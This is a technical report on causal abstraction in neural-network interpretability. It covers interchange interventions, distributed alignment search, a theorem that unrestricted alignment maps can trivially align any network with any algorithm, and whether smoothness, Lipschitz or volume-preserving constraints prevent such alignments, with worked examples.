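# Smoothness, Lipschitz and invertibility constraints on the maps that align neural networks with algorithms

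## What is an alignment map, and what does it mean to restrict it?

Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more complicated system. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) propose it as a common foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the computation inside a trained neural network. There, the complicated system is the network and the simple model is an algorithm that a person can read. To compare them, researchers need an alignment map, which translates the network's internal numbers into the algorithm's variables. The result depends on which maps they allow. A flexible enough map will match almost any algorithm to almost any network, but researchers who allow only rigid maps can miss an algorithm that the network does implement.

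### An algorithm, a network and a swap

An algorithm here is a graph of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the variables feeding into it. An intervention overrides a variable's rule by fixing its value. The running example in this literature is hierarchical equality, a task that psychologists have long used to test relational reasoning. The input is four objects, and the correct answer is the truth value of (x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4), which is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False if only one does. For example, the answer is True for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), and False for (A, B, C, C).

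The natural algorithm has two intermediate variables, one for whether the left pair matches and one for whether the right pair does, and compares them at the end. Another algorithm computes only whether the left pair matches, then does the rest in a single final step. Yet another copies x1 into its only intermediate variable and does all the computation in the final step. All of these algorithms give the right answer on every input, so we can't tell from a network's outputs which of them, if any, it runs.

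Evidence that a network implements an algorithm has to come from inside the network. A network is a sequence of layers, each of which turns one vector of numbers, the hidden state, into the next. It implements the algorithm if interventions on its hidden states have the same effects as the matching interventions on the algorithm. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) expresses this as one consistency equation: translating the network's state into the algorithm's and then running the algorithm must give the same result as running the network and then translating.

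The usual way to check is an interchange intervention. Choose a layer whose hidden states have d coordinates, and a map φ that re-expresses each hidden state as d latent coordinates. Assign a group of latent coordinates, called a block, to each variable of the algorithm, and put whatever is left over in a block that belongs to no variable. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, to get hidden states h_b and h_s. Encode both with φ. In the encoded base, overwrite the block of one variable, say variable i, with the source's value for that block, and map the mixture back:

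h′ = φ⁻¹( block i of φ(h_s), every other block of φ(h_b) )

The remaining layers then run on h′ as if it were an ordinary hidden state. The algorithm runs on the base input with variable i fixed at the value it takes on the source. The test is whether the two outputs agree.

Geiger and colleagues work this through on a small network that they built by hand for three shapes. Four of the eight neurons in its first hidden layer depend only on the left pair and four only on the right, so φ can be the identity and the blocks are those two groups of neurons. Suppose the base input is (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square). The left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is False. In the source input, (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle), only the right pair matches, and the answer is again False. When the right-hand block is swapped, the algorithm combines "left pair matches"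 from the base with "right pair matches" from the source and outputs True, which neither input produces alone. The network also outputs True. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, which makes 6,561 base–source pairs for a swap of one variable and 531,441 combinations for a swap of both from separate sources. The network gives the same output as the algorithm on all of them.

Trained networks rarely agree with the algorithm on every intervention, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a score of 1 for every variable means that all possible interventions produce the same effect in both models. Hierarchical equality has two possible answers, so guessing gives an IIA of about 0.5. When the source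 equals the base, IIA is ordinary accuracy on the task. IIA measures only final outputs, not whether h′ resembles a hidden state that the network would produce on a real input, and a mixture of two encoded states often won't.

### Finding the map by gradient descent

In the hand-built network, the neurons already fall into blocks, but in a trained network they need not. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows how badly this can mislead, using a two-neuron network that computes "p and q". The network encodes False as 0 and True as 1, rotates the pair (p, q) by 20 degrees to get its hidden state (h1, h2), and answers True when h1 + h2 − 1.8 is positive. It gives the correct answer on all four inputs.

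Suppose we align p with the neuron h1. The base input (False, True) gives the hidden state (−0.34, 0.94), and the source input (True, True) gives (0.60, 1.28). Replacing p with its source value should make the conjunction true. But replacing h1 with its source value gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network still outputs False and the alignment fails. The network does implement the algorithm, but in coordinates rotated 20 degrees from the neurons. If we first rotate the hidden state back, the latent coordinates are exactly p and q. The same swap then turns (0, 1) into (1, 1), which maps back to the source's hidden state, and the network outputs True.

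Distributed alignment search (DAS), which the same paper introduces, looks for such coordinates automatically. The researcher picks a layer and fixes the size of each block. φ starts as an orthogonal matrix, which is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. For each base and source, the algorithm supplies the answer that the network should give after the swap. The training loss is the cross-entropy between that answer and the network's output distribution after the swap. Gradient descent passes the error back through the later layers and φ⁻¹ but adjusts only the matrix, whereas an earlier method, from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), used interchange interventions to train the network itself towards an algorithm. In DAS, the researcher must search for the block size manually. Boundless DAS, a variant from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), replaces this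 search with a learned mask.

On a three-layer network trained for hierarchical equality, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer for the algorithm with two equality variables, using 16 neurons and an intervention size of 8. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached at most 0.60. In the third layer, the DAS rotation scored 0.50, no better than guessing. The rival algorithm, which copies x1, stayed close to 0.5 in every layer. These are the best of three runs, measured on the training data, so the 1.00 is somewhat optimistic. The gap between the algorithms is still large, and gaps like this make DAS useful because they show that some hypotheses fail.

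### What the definition requires

None of this requires φ to be linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines φ in general as a bijection, in each layer, from the hidden states onto latent vectors with the same number of coordinates, so that every latent vector comes from exactly one hidden state. If φ merged two hidden states, encoding and decoding would lose information, and even swapping no coordinates could change the network's behaviour. If φ missed part of the latent space, some mixtures would have no corresponding hidden state.

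Alignment maps are invertible by definition, so requiring invertibility adds no restriction. The restriction added in practice is linearity. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), for instance, assumes that the latent vector is z = Qh with Q orthonormal. The usual justification is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store information in linear subspaces of their hidden states. Geiger and colleagues noted in 2023 that DAS would be well defined for any invertible and differentiable map, but harder to implement efficiently. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) adopts this generality at least in its wording, describing φ as a learnable, invertible alignment function.

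### Continuous, smooth, Lipschitz

Between the orthogonal matrices and the set of all bijections lie several classes that mathematicians have named, and each forbids something different.

A map is continuous if nearby points stay nearby. A homeomorphism is a bijection that is continuous in both directions, so it can bend and stretch space but not tear it. A smooth map has derivatives of every order, and a diffeomorphism is a smooth bijection whose inverse is also smooth. These qualitative conditions rule out tears and kinks, but they don't limit how much the map can stretch space.

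A Lipschitz condition limits how much a map can stretch distances. The map φ is Lipschitz if some number L satisfies |φ(a) − φ(b)| ≤ L·|a − b| for every pair of points a and b. The smallest such L is its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which φ stretches a distance. If the inverse is Lipschitz too, φ is bi-Lipschitz, and the product of the two constants is the distortion K, which is always at least 1. The product is useful because a bound on one constant alone would mostly restrict the choice of units. For example, multiplying every coordinate by 100 has a Lipschitz constant of 100, but its inverse has a constant of 1/100, so K is still 1.

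Six maps of the plane show how the classes come apart. The values of K are calculations made here.

| Map sends (x, y) to | Continuous both ways | Smooth both ways | K on the whole plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| a rotation of (x, y) | yes | yes | 1 |
| (x − y, y), a shear | yes | yes | 2.62 |
| (x, y + \|x\|), a bend | yes | no | 2.62 |
| (x, y + x²) | yes | yes | infinite |
| (x³, y) | yes | no | infinite |
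| (x, y) if x < 0, (x, y + 1) otherwise: a tear | no | no | infinite |

The shear matters for interpretability. If a network writes one variable along the direction (1, 0) and another along (1, 1), the shear separates them exactly, but no rotation can, because the two directions are not perpendicular. Linear maps can also distort a great deal. For example, the shear (x − 10y, y) has a K of about 102.

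The bend is bi-Lipschitz but has a kink along the line x = 0, so a distortion bound does not imply smoothness. Smoothness does not imply a distortion bound either, since the map (x, y + x²) is a diffeomorphism whose slope grows without bound as x grows. Like every diffeomorphism, it has finite distortion on any bounded region. The hidden states in an experiment always lie in a bounded region, so a diffeomorphism has a finite K there, but its smoothness does not limit how large K is. The cube map is smooth, but its inverse, the cube root, has infinite slope at x = 0, so the map has no finite K on any bounded region around that line.

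The tear slides half the plane up by one unit. Two points a billionth of a unit apart, on either side of the cut, end up about one unit apart. The tear is still a bijection, since its inverse slides the half-plane back down, and the definition of causal abstraction allows it just as it allows a rotation.

### Coordinates inside a block make no difference

Computing K for the φ that a search returns can give a meaningless number, because many different maps describe the same alignment. The following argument is this report's own derivation.

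Let z_1, …, z_k be the blocks of φ(h), including the unused one, and let β be a map that applies a bijection β_i to each block z_i. Suppose we replace φ with ψ = β ∘ φ. To swap block i under ψ, we overwrite β_i(z_i) of the base with β_i(z_i) of the source. Decoding first undoes β block by block, which leaves the source's z_i alongside the base's other blocks. Swapping block i under φ gives the same combination, so φ⁻¹ sends it to the same h′. The hidden state, the network's output and the IIA are therefore identical under φ and ψ.

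The converse also holds. Swapping block i from a source into a base leaves the base unchanged exactly when the two hidden states have the same value of that block. The swaps therefore determine which hidden states share a block value, and two maps that agree on this for every block can differ only by some β. So an alignment is identified by how each block partitions the space of hidden states, and the labels on the parts are arbitrary.

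If the first latent coordinate is a block of its own, swapping the interval from 0 to 1 with the interval from 1 to 2 on that coordinate makes the map discontinuous along three lines in the plane but leaves every intervention unchanged. Multiplying one block by 1,000 and leaving the rest alone gives an orthogonal map a K of 1,000, again without changing any experiment. A restriction on alignments must therefore require only that *some* choice of coordinates within the blocks meets the bound, and the distortion of an alignment is best defined as the smallest K that any such choice achieves.

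When the alignment is a linear map of the plane and each block has one coordinate, each block divides the plane into parallel lines. The two sets of lines cross at an angle θ of at most 90 degrees, and that smallest K is the cotangent of θ/2. For an orthogonal map the lines cross at right angles, so the value is 1. For the shear in the table they cross at 45 degrees, so rescaling the blocks can reduce K from 2.62 to 2.41 but no further. The usual restriction to orthogonal matrices therefore assumes both that the alignment is linear and that the network keeps its variables at right angles to each other.

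Changing the coordinates within a block doesn't affect swaps of the whole block, but it can expose structure inside. In the 2023 experiments, Geiger and colleagues froze the rotation they had found and trained a second one within a single block, to see whether part of it carried something simpler than the variable assigned to the block. For left equality, they looked for the identity of the first object and did not find it (IIA of about 0.51). They ran the same check on BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence entails another. The block for "this word entails that word" had a perfect IIA at the ninth layer, and it split almost perfectly (0.97 to 0.98) into the identities of the two words. A perfect score shows that a block is enough to carry a variable, but the network may be storing only the variable's inputs there and combining them later.

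### Two tests for a class of maps

A restriction on φ has to be judged on two counts. The first is whether it excludes trivial alignments, meaning those with high IIA that exist whether or not the network implements the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm aligns with any network that solves the task if φ can be any bijection. A restriction can be tested by running the search on a network that cannot be implementing the algorithm, such as one with random weights, and checking that IIA stays low. Even orthogonal maps, which DAS searches over, do not always pass this test. When Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on random networks, it could not raise IIA in small ones, but IIA did rise once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input. They take this as evidence that DAS cannot build new behaviour out of random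 structure. That is a fair reading for small layers, but the result for very wide layers suggests the opposite, since a random network has no algorithm to find.

The other test is whether the class keeps non-linear codes that the network actually uses. Some networks may carry a variable in the length of a vector, or store successive items at smaller and smaller scales along the same directions, as in onion codes. If later layers read the variable from such a code, a good class must contain a map that puts the variable in its own block, so that swapping the block changes only that variable. Either test is easy to pass alone. The set of all bijections keeps every code but excludes nothing. The identity map leaves little room for trivial alignments, but it misses even a code rotated by 20 degrees.

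## How can an unrestricted map align any network with any algorithm?

The proof that an unrestricted map can align any network with any algorithm relies mostly on counting. The map has to give the right result only on the hidden states that real inputs produce and on the mixtures that swaps make from them. There are countably many of these, meaning that they fit in a list, even if it is endless. A layer of real-valued neurons has uncountably many possible hidden states, more than any list can hold, so there are always enough unused states to choose, one mixture at a time, which output the network will give.

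### The theorem and its assumptions

Theorem 1 of Sutter and colleagues shows that any algorithm and network that together meet five assumptions have alignment maps, one per layer, under which every interchange intervention makes the network give the output that the algorithm predicts. This includes swaps of several variables at once, and swaps whose source run itself contained swaps. The theorem doesn't cover setting a block to a value that no run produces, but DAS doesn't test those interventions either.

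The assumptions are:

1. The inputs are countable. Text qualifies, because strings are finite and so is the vocabulary. So do digital images.
2. Every layer is injective: two different inputs never give the same hidden state, so a hidden state identifies its input.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each possible output, some hidden state makes the remaining layers rank that output strictly first, with no tie.
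4. The order of the variables fits the order of the layers. The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable a neuron of its own, respecting which variables feed into which, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

None of the five concerns how the network arrives at its answers.

### The construction in one layer

Suppose an algorithm has one intermediate variable, V, placed in a layer with d coordinates. The first latent coordinate is V's block, and the others belong to no variable.

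The first step defines φ on the observed states, meaning the hidden states that real inputs produce, so that their latent vectors differ in every coordinate. This is possible because the observed states can be listed, and each can be assigned a different real number. Any single coordinate then identifies the hidden state and, by assumption 2, the input. V's block therefore determines the value of V, although only through a lookup table that can be arbitrary.

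The second step deals with swaps. When the source and base differ, replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives a vector, which we call a mixed latent, that is not the latent vector of any observed state. Its first coordinate identifies the source, which fixes V, and its other coordinates identify the base, which fixes everything else the algorithm reads. The mixed latent therefore determines the output that the algorithm predicts. We can still choose where φ⁻¹ sends it, so we pick an unobserved hidden state, called a stand-in, from which the rest of the network gives that output.

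Each mixed latent needs its own stand-in. For each output, Assumption 3 supplies a hidden state at which that output is the most probable. Let m₁ be its probability there and m₂ the probability of the runner-up. Any change in the output distribution smaller than (m₁ − m₂)/2 leaves the same output most probable. Because the network is continuous, the change stays below this limit throughout some small ball around the hidden state. The ball still contains uncountably many points after the observed states are removed, and there are only countably many mixed latents, so each can have a different stand-in.

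So far φ pairs one countable set of vectors, the observed states and stand-ins, with another, the latents in use. The third step extends φ to the whole space. φ leaves vectors in neither set unchanged. For a vector in the latent set but not in the first set, Sutter and colleagues find an image by applying φ⁻¹ repeatedly until they reach a vector outside the latent set.

With finitely many inputs this walk always ends, but with infinitely many, some choices in the first step can make it run forever. For example, suppose the observed states are (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and so on, and φ lowers each coordinate by one. If (0, 0) is not a stand-in, a walk that starts there goes through every observed state and never stops. An easy repair, made here, is to choose latents that avoid all the observed states, then stand-ins that avoid all the latents. Every walk then ends after one step, and the theorem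 holds.

### Four inputs, worked by hand

In another example made for this report, the inputs are pairs of bits (p, q), and the correct answer is True when p = q. The algorithm copies p into V and then compares V with q.

The network, however, has already made the comparison by the layer we examine. The first neuron, h₁, is 1 if the bits match and −1 if they don't. The second, h₂, is 1 + 2p + q, which takes a different value for each pair of bits. The remaining layers output True when h₁ is positive and ignore h₂, so nothing after this layer compares p with anything.

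| Input (p, q) | Answer | Hidden state | Latent vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = (0, 0) | True | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| b = (0, 1) | False | (−1, 2) | (2, 2) |
| c = (1, 0) | False | (−1, 3) | (3, 3) |
| d = (1, 1) | True | (1, 4) | (4, 4) |

V's block is the first latent coordinate. The values 1 and 2 stand for V = 0, and the values 3 and 4 for V = 1. If we number the inputs from 1 to 4, swapping V from source i into base j gives the latent vector (i, j). Twelve of the sixteen combinations are mixed (i ≠ j). φ⁻¹ sends each of these to a stand-in whose first coordinate is 1 or −1, whichever gives the answer the algorithm predicts, and whose second coordinate is the digits i and j written side by side. The next table shows the hidden state for each combination.

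| | Base a (q = 0) | Base b (q = 1) | Base c (q = 0) | Base d (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source a (V = 0) | (1, 1) | (−1, 12) | (1, 13) | (−1, 14) |
| Source b (V = 0) | (1, 21) | (−1, 2) | (1, 23) | (−1, 24) |
| Source c (V = 1) | (−1, 31) | (1, 32) | (−1, 3) | (1, 34) |
| Source d (V = 1) | (−1, 41) | (1, 42) | (−1, 43) | (1, 4) |

With source c and base a, the algorithm compares V = 1 with q = 0 and predicts False. φ⁻¹ sends the mixed latent (3, 1) to (−1, 31), and the network outputs False because h₁ is negative. We put this answer into φ⁻¹ when we filled in the table, so the network did not compare anything. The network agrees with the algorithm on all sixteen combinations, so the IIA is 1.

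We still have to extend φ to the rest of the plane. For instance, the hidden state (2, 3) comes from no input and is not a stand-in, but as a latent vector it belongs to source b and base c. One step back leads to (1, 23), which is not a latent in use, so φ sends (2, 3) there. From (4, 4) the walk takes two steps, first to (1, 4), which is a latent in use, and then to (−1, 14). The finished map moves 29 points and leaves every other point where it was.

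No linear map can do this. If φ is linear, a swap adds t(source) − t(base) to h₁, where t is a fixed linear function of the hidden state. Swapping V from c into a must turn True into False, so t(a) − t(c) must be at least 1. Swapping it from c into b must turn False into True, so t(c) − t(b) must be more than 1. Adding these inequalities gives t(a) − t(b) > 2. But swapping V from b into a must leave the answer True, which requires t(a) − t(b) < 1.

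The perfect alignment depends entirely on h₂, the neuron that the network doesn't use. If h₂ were 0 for every input, the layer would hold only the answer, so b and c would share one hidden state, and a and d would share another. Each pair of source and base states would then correspond to four input combinations. The correct answer is True for two of them and False for the other two, so every bijection would get exactly half of them right. Because h₂ retains some information about the input, the best possible IIA is 1 instead of 0.5, even though h₂ has no influence on the output.

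In this example V's block carries more than V, since it identifies the whole source input. The IIA would still be 1 if the block carried only V. We could give a, b, c and d the latents (0, 1), (0, 2), (1, 3) and (1, 4), so that the first coordinate is exactly V. A swap then either changes nothing or flips the first coordinate, so only four mixed latents need stand-ins.

### What the proof uses and what it never secures

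The proof relies on φ being allowed to be any bijection and on each output having enough unused hidden states. It uses the network's continuity once, to find the ball of stand-ins, but it never makes φ continuous. In the example, φ moves state b from (−1, 2) to (2, 2) and leaves every point close to b in place, so φ is discontinuous at b, and neither φ nor its inverse has a Lipschitz constant. This does not settle whether a continuous or smooth map could do the same job, since such a map would have to match φ only at the listed points.

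The proof also guarantees nothing about new inputs. Suppose a fifth input has p = q = 1, like d, and its hidden state is (1, 4.001). φ maps this vector to itself. Swapping in V from b should change the answer to False, because V becomes 0 while q is 1. But the mixed latent is (2, 4.001), which φ⁻¹ also maps to itself, and the network outputs True because 2 is positive. On new inputs the constructed map is almost always the identity, so the alignment there is just the hypothesis that the first neuron stores V, and it will generalise about as well as that hypothesis does.

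Assumption 5 matters less for IIA than for the theorem. Suppose the network gets some of its n inputs wrong, and we test every ordered pair of source and base. The map can't correct errors in the n cases where the source equals the base, because the intervention changes nothing, but it can still produce the required output in all the others. By our own calculation, IIA is therefore 1 − (1 − accuracy)/n. A network that guesses between two answers and is right on half of 1,000 inputs could have an IIA of 0.9995. Sutter and colleagues' finding of high IIA in small language models that can't do the task therefore doesn't conflict with the theorem.

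### Do real networks meet the assumptions?

Countability holds for anything that runs on a computer, but a computer's finite precision also removes the uncountable supply of stand-ins. A layer of 512 neurons at 16 bits each can still have up to 2⁸¹⁹² hidden states, far more than the about 2⁴⁰ pairs of source and base that a million inputs form. Finite precision does limit the first step, since a 16-bit coordinate takes at most 65,536 values and can't tell a million inputs apart, but a block of two coordinates can.

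Injectivity looks like the most doubtful assumption, because many parts of a network discard information. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that the linear maps, normalisation layers and attention operations of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, are not one-to-one on arbitrary vectors. It distinguishes this from whether a model is one-to-one on the inputs it actually receives, which is what assumption 2 requires and which can still hold.

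Sutter and colleagues prove this second property for transformers at initialisation. Each transformer layer adds its result to its input, so two different hidden states can become identical only if the added results exactly cancel the difference between them. With all the other weights fixed, this would require one particular weight to equal one particular number, which has probability zero when weights are drawn from a continuous distribution. There are only countably many pairs of inputs, so the probability that any pair produces identical hidden states is also zero. The result applies to the hidden states at all token positions taken together and assumes no rounding.

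*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, different prompts give different states at the last token, on which much of a language model's output depends, and that this remains true during training. The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' last-token states as a function of the weights. If every component of the model is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point, this distance is zero either for all weights or only on a set of weights with no volume. The paper rules out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different states. Random initialisation avoids the zero-volume set with probability one, and gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1 can't map a region of positive volume into it, so injectivity holds after any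 finite number of training steps.

The proof requires a smooth activation function such as GELU and a finite context length. Someone could still build a collision by hand, for example by giving two words the same embedding. In experiments, Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no collisions in any model or layer. The closest last-token states in Llama-3.1-8B were 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last. Their algorithm recovered all 100 prompts exactly from the hidden states of one layer of GPT-2 Small.

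These gaps can become very narrow. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no exact collisions in LLaMA-3 or Qwen models at full precision or after rounding activations to 8 bits, but a modest number after rounding to 4 bits. As the context grows, the hidden states for the hardest pairs of prompts also move closer together relative to the distance between the inputs. An unrestricted map can separate distinct states however close they are, but a limit on how much the map can stretch distances would make this much harder.

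Injectivity undermines causal analyses that use unrestricted maps, although Nikolaou and colleagues take it as a sound foundation for causal and probing analyses. If the last-token state identifies the whole prompt, it preserves the input information that the trivial alignment needs. A map that works as a lookup table can then read any function of the prompt from that state, including functions that the network never computes.

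The proof has one real weakness, which arises only when an algorithm has variables in several layers. The proof then works through the layers in order and treats the results of earlier swaps as additional observed states, so the next layer must keep the stand-ins apart too. Read literally, assumption 2 doesn't cover stand-ins, because no real input produces them. There are so many possible stand-ins that in most networks we can probably choose ones that the next layer keeps apart, but the published proof doesn't include this step.

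Assumption 3 can fail at the output. A language model scores each token by multiplying the final hidden state with that token's weight vector. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the hidden state, so one token's weight vector can be a weighted average of others. Its score is then the same average of their scores and can never be strictly the highest. This is a consequence of the softmax bottleneck, the limit that a small final layer puts on the output distributions a model can produce. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge the problem but cite Grivas and co-authors, who found that such unreachable tokens are rare in practice. The assumption also only has to hold for the outputs that the task uses, which in their language-model experiments are the first tokens of people's names.

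### The reply that this is overfitting

Sutter and colleagues agree with the obvious objection that the constructed map has memorised the inputs it is tested on. They describe the map as a form of extreme overfitting that needs perfect information about both the hidden states and the network. They add that the theorem does not guarantee that anyone can learn such a map from limited data, or that it would work on unseen inputs.

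Their own experiments support the reply in part. On hierarchical equality, they used a trainable non-linear map to try to align a trained three-layer network with the implausible algorithm that only copies x₁. The map's IIA on its own training examples exceeded 0.99 when there were 1,000 of them, but did not exceed 0.55 when there were 1,280,000. The hidden states still contained the information, since they found no two identical states among 1,280,000 in any of ten repetitions. But the differences between some states had become very small. The closest pair was 0.085 apart at the input and only 0.00033 apart in the third layer. Pairs that differed in whether the left or right objects matched stayed at least 0.015 apart on average across the repetitions. A map of limited size could memorise such small differences for a thousand examples, but not for a million.

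In the language-model experiments, the task is to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something, so "Kristi gave it to" continues with "Juana" if those are the two people in the story. A trained non-linear map reached near-perfect IIA on a randomly initialised model, on sentences that were not in the map's training data. Holding out whole sentences did not rule out memorisation, however, because the test sentences used the same names as the training sentences, and the map could learn facts about individual names and reuse them. When Sutter and colleagues gave the two sets different names, they could no longer align the random model, but they could still align the fully trained model perfectly.

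The theorem is correct even though its map overfits and is therefore worthless as an explanation. The definition of causal abstraction requires agreement only on a fixed set of inputs, so a map that memorises every case satisfies it. Ruling out such a map requires adding a condition to the definition, either that the alignment also holds on inputs not used to find it or that φ belongs to a smaller class.

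## Do continuity, smoothness and invertibility rule the construction out?

Continuity, smoothness and invertibility do not rule out the construction when there are finitely many inputs. The construction for an unrestricted map fixes φ at only finitely many points. With n inputs and one variable, these are the n observed states and the n(n − 1) stand-ins. For any two equal-length finite lists of distinct points in two or more dimensions, some diffeomorphism maps the first list to the second, so a diffeomorphism can reach the same perfect IIA. With infinitely many inputs, continuity does exclude some alignments, but trivial ones remain.

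### Moving one point at a time

To move one point on the list while keeping all the others fixed, we first draw a path of straight segments from its present position to its target, avoiding every other point. Such a path always exists in two or more dimensions, because finitely many points cannot separate one part of the space from another. We then put a tube around the first segment, thin enough to leave the other points outside.

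If the segment runs from p to q, we define a flow that gives each point x the velocity (q − p)·b(x), where b is a smooth function that equals 1 on the segment and 0 outside the tube. After one unit of time, the point that started at p has reached q, and nothing outside the tube has moved. The flow is smooth, and running it backwards undoes it, so it is a diffeomorphism. We repeat this for each segment of the path.

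A target may already hold another point on the list, so we first move every point to an empty temporary position and then move each one to its target. Composing these flows gives a single diffeomorphism that sends every point on the list to its target.

The argument fails only in one dimension, which is the case of a layer with a single neuron. A continuous bijection of the line either preserves or reverses the order of all points, so it cannot map 1, 2, 3 to 1, 3, 2.

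### A smooth map for the four-input example

The φ in the earlier example with four inputs was discontinuous. The following smooth replacement is our own calculation:

φ(h₁, h₂) = (u, 11h₂ − 10u), where u = h₁ − g(h₂)

Here g is a smooth function that we still have to choose. To invert φ at a latent vector (u, v), compute h₂ = (10u + v)/11 and then h₁ = u + g(h₂).

As before, the four observed states should get the latents (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), and swapping V from source i into base j gives the latent (i, j). The map φ⁻¹ sends this to a hidden state with h₂ = (10i + j)/11. The sixteen combinations give sixteen different values of h₂, so we can choose g at each value to make h₁ equal 1 or −1, as the algorithm requires. For example, source c and base a give the latent (3, 1) and h₂ = 31/11. The algorithm predicts False, so we set g(31/11) = −4, which makes h₁ = −1. The IIA is 1,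 as it was for the discontinuous map.

The function g has to change by 2 between some values of h₂ that are only 1/11 apart, so its slope must reach at least 22 somewhere. A smooth function can be arbitrarily steep, so requiring smoothness does not rule this out.

Smoothness even makes this trivial alignment harder to detect. The discontinuous map failed on a fifth input with p = q = 1 and the hidden state (1, 4.001), very close to that of input d. If g is constant in a small interval around each of the sixteen values, the smooth φ sends the new state to (4, 4.011). Swapping in V from b gives (2, 4.011), which φ⁻¹ maps to a state with h₁ = −1, and the network correctly outputs False. A continuous lookup table also gives the right answers for close neighbours of its entries, so it can pass a test on new inputs that resemble the old ones.

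### Stricter kinds of smoothness

Several stricter conditions do not rule the construction out either. A class of maps is n-transitive if, for any two ordered lists of n distinct points, some map in the class carries the first list to the second. In *n-Transitivity of Certain Diffeomorphism Groups*, Michor and Vizman prove that smooth maps, real-analytic maps, volume-preserving maps and the symplectic maps of classical mechanics each form an n-transitive class for every finite n, in two or more dimensions. They describe the result for smooth maps in general as folklore.

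Tubes cannot work in the real-analytic case, because a real-analytic map that leaves every point of some open region in place must leave every point of the space in place. Michor and Vizman treat a list of n points as one point in the space of all such lists. They choose flows that each push one point in one direction and barely move the others. By combining these flows for short times, they can reach every nearby list. The space of lists is connected in two or more dimensions, so a chain of short steps leads from any list to any other.

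A volume-preserving map can change a region's shape but not its volume. The tube flow does not preserve volume, because it compresses space at one end of the tube and expands it at the other. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, sketch a fix for three or more dimensions. They add a second flow, confined to the part of the tube where the velocity fades, that cancels these volume changes. The moving point still travels along its segment, and the other points on the list still do not move.

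In the four-input example, φ multiplies every area by 11. Dividing the second latent coordinate by 11 makes φ preserve area. This rescaling changes no intervention, because that coordinate is a block of its own. Requiring φ to preserve volume therefore does not exclude this trivial alignment.

### What changes with infinitely many inputs

A homeomorphism preserves properties that can't be checked on a finite set of points. It maps convergent sequences to convergent sequences, connected regions to connected regions, and rings to rings. The last property will matter for variables encoded in vector length. The next three arguments, derived in this report, show how far these properties restrict an alignment.

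Suppose infinitely many observed states converge to a state h that also comes from an input, and V alternates between 0 and 1 along the sequence. We use each state as a source and swap its value of V into a base whose answer depends on V. Because φ and its inverse are continuous, the swapped states converge to the state we get by using h as the source. If one answer scores strictly highest there, the network gives that answer for all but finitely many of the other sources. The algorithm's predictions keep alternating, so the alignment is wrong infinitely often. An unrestricted bijection avoids the problem because it can send neighbouring states far apart. Still, this argument excludes only variables that keep changing at smaller and smaller scales, which few people would propose.

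States that fill a region restrict φ more severely. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the later layers output True when h₁ is positive. The algorithm outputs True when V = q, where V is 1 when the first latent coordinate is positive and q is 1 when the second is. If the inputs vary enough for the mixed latents to fill the plane, the algorithm predicts True on two opposite quadrants and False on the other two. The network's True region is a single half-plane, and no homeomorphism can turn one connected region into two separate ones. So no continuous φ with these blocks can reach an IIA of 1.

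A third neuron removes this obstacle. Let p and q now be any non-zero real numbers, with True as the correct answer when their signs match. The network has already multiplied them by the layer we examine, whose hidden state is (pq, p, q). The later layers output True when the first neuron is positive and ignore the other two. The algorithm copies p into V and compares its sign with that of q afterwards. Take

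φ(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (h₂, h₃, h₁ − h₂h₃)

This is a diffeomorphism, and it sends each observed state to (p, q, 0). If the first coordinate is V's block, swapping in V from a source with the value p′ gives (p′, q, 0). φ⁻¹ maps this to (p′q, p′, q), so the network outputs True exactly when p′ and q have the same sign. The IIA is 1 on all pairs of inputs, including inputs not used to find φ. The swapped state is also the state the network would produce on the real input (p′, q).

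Yet nothing after this layer compares p with q, and φ⁻¹ does the multiplication. The layer stores p, so the alignment correctly describes what information is present but not how the network uses it. Neither a smoothness constraint nor a test on new inputs can expose this mistake. The half-plane argument does not apply, because the mixed latents fill only a surface in three-dimensional space, and the two True regions on that surface can lie inside one connected half-space.

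The same trick works whenever the layers up to the one we examine form a diffeomorphism that keeps the number of coordinates constant. φ can then undo those layers, making the latent vector the input itself. Swapping in the x₁ coordinates from another input and mapping back gives exactly the hidden state for the input with that first object. For hierarchical equality, this would align all three of the earlier algorithms, even the one that only copies x₁, and their IIA would equal the network's accuracy on the recombined inputs. The network that Sutter and colleagues trained has 16 input numbers and 16 neurons per hidden layer, so its widths match, but an activation function such as ReLU, which turns every negative number into 0, would prevent its layers from being bijections.

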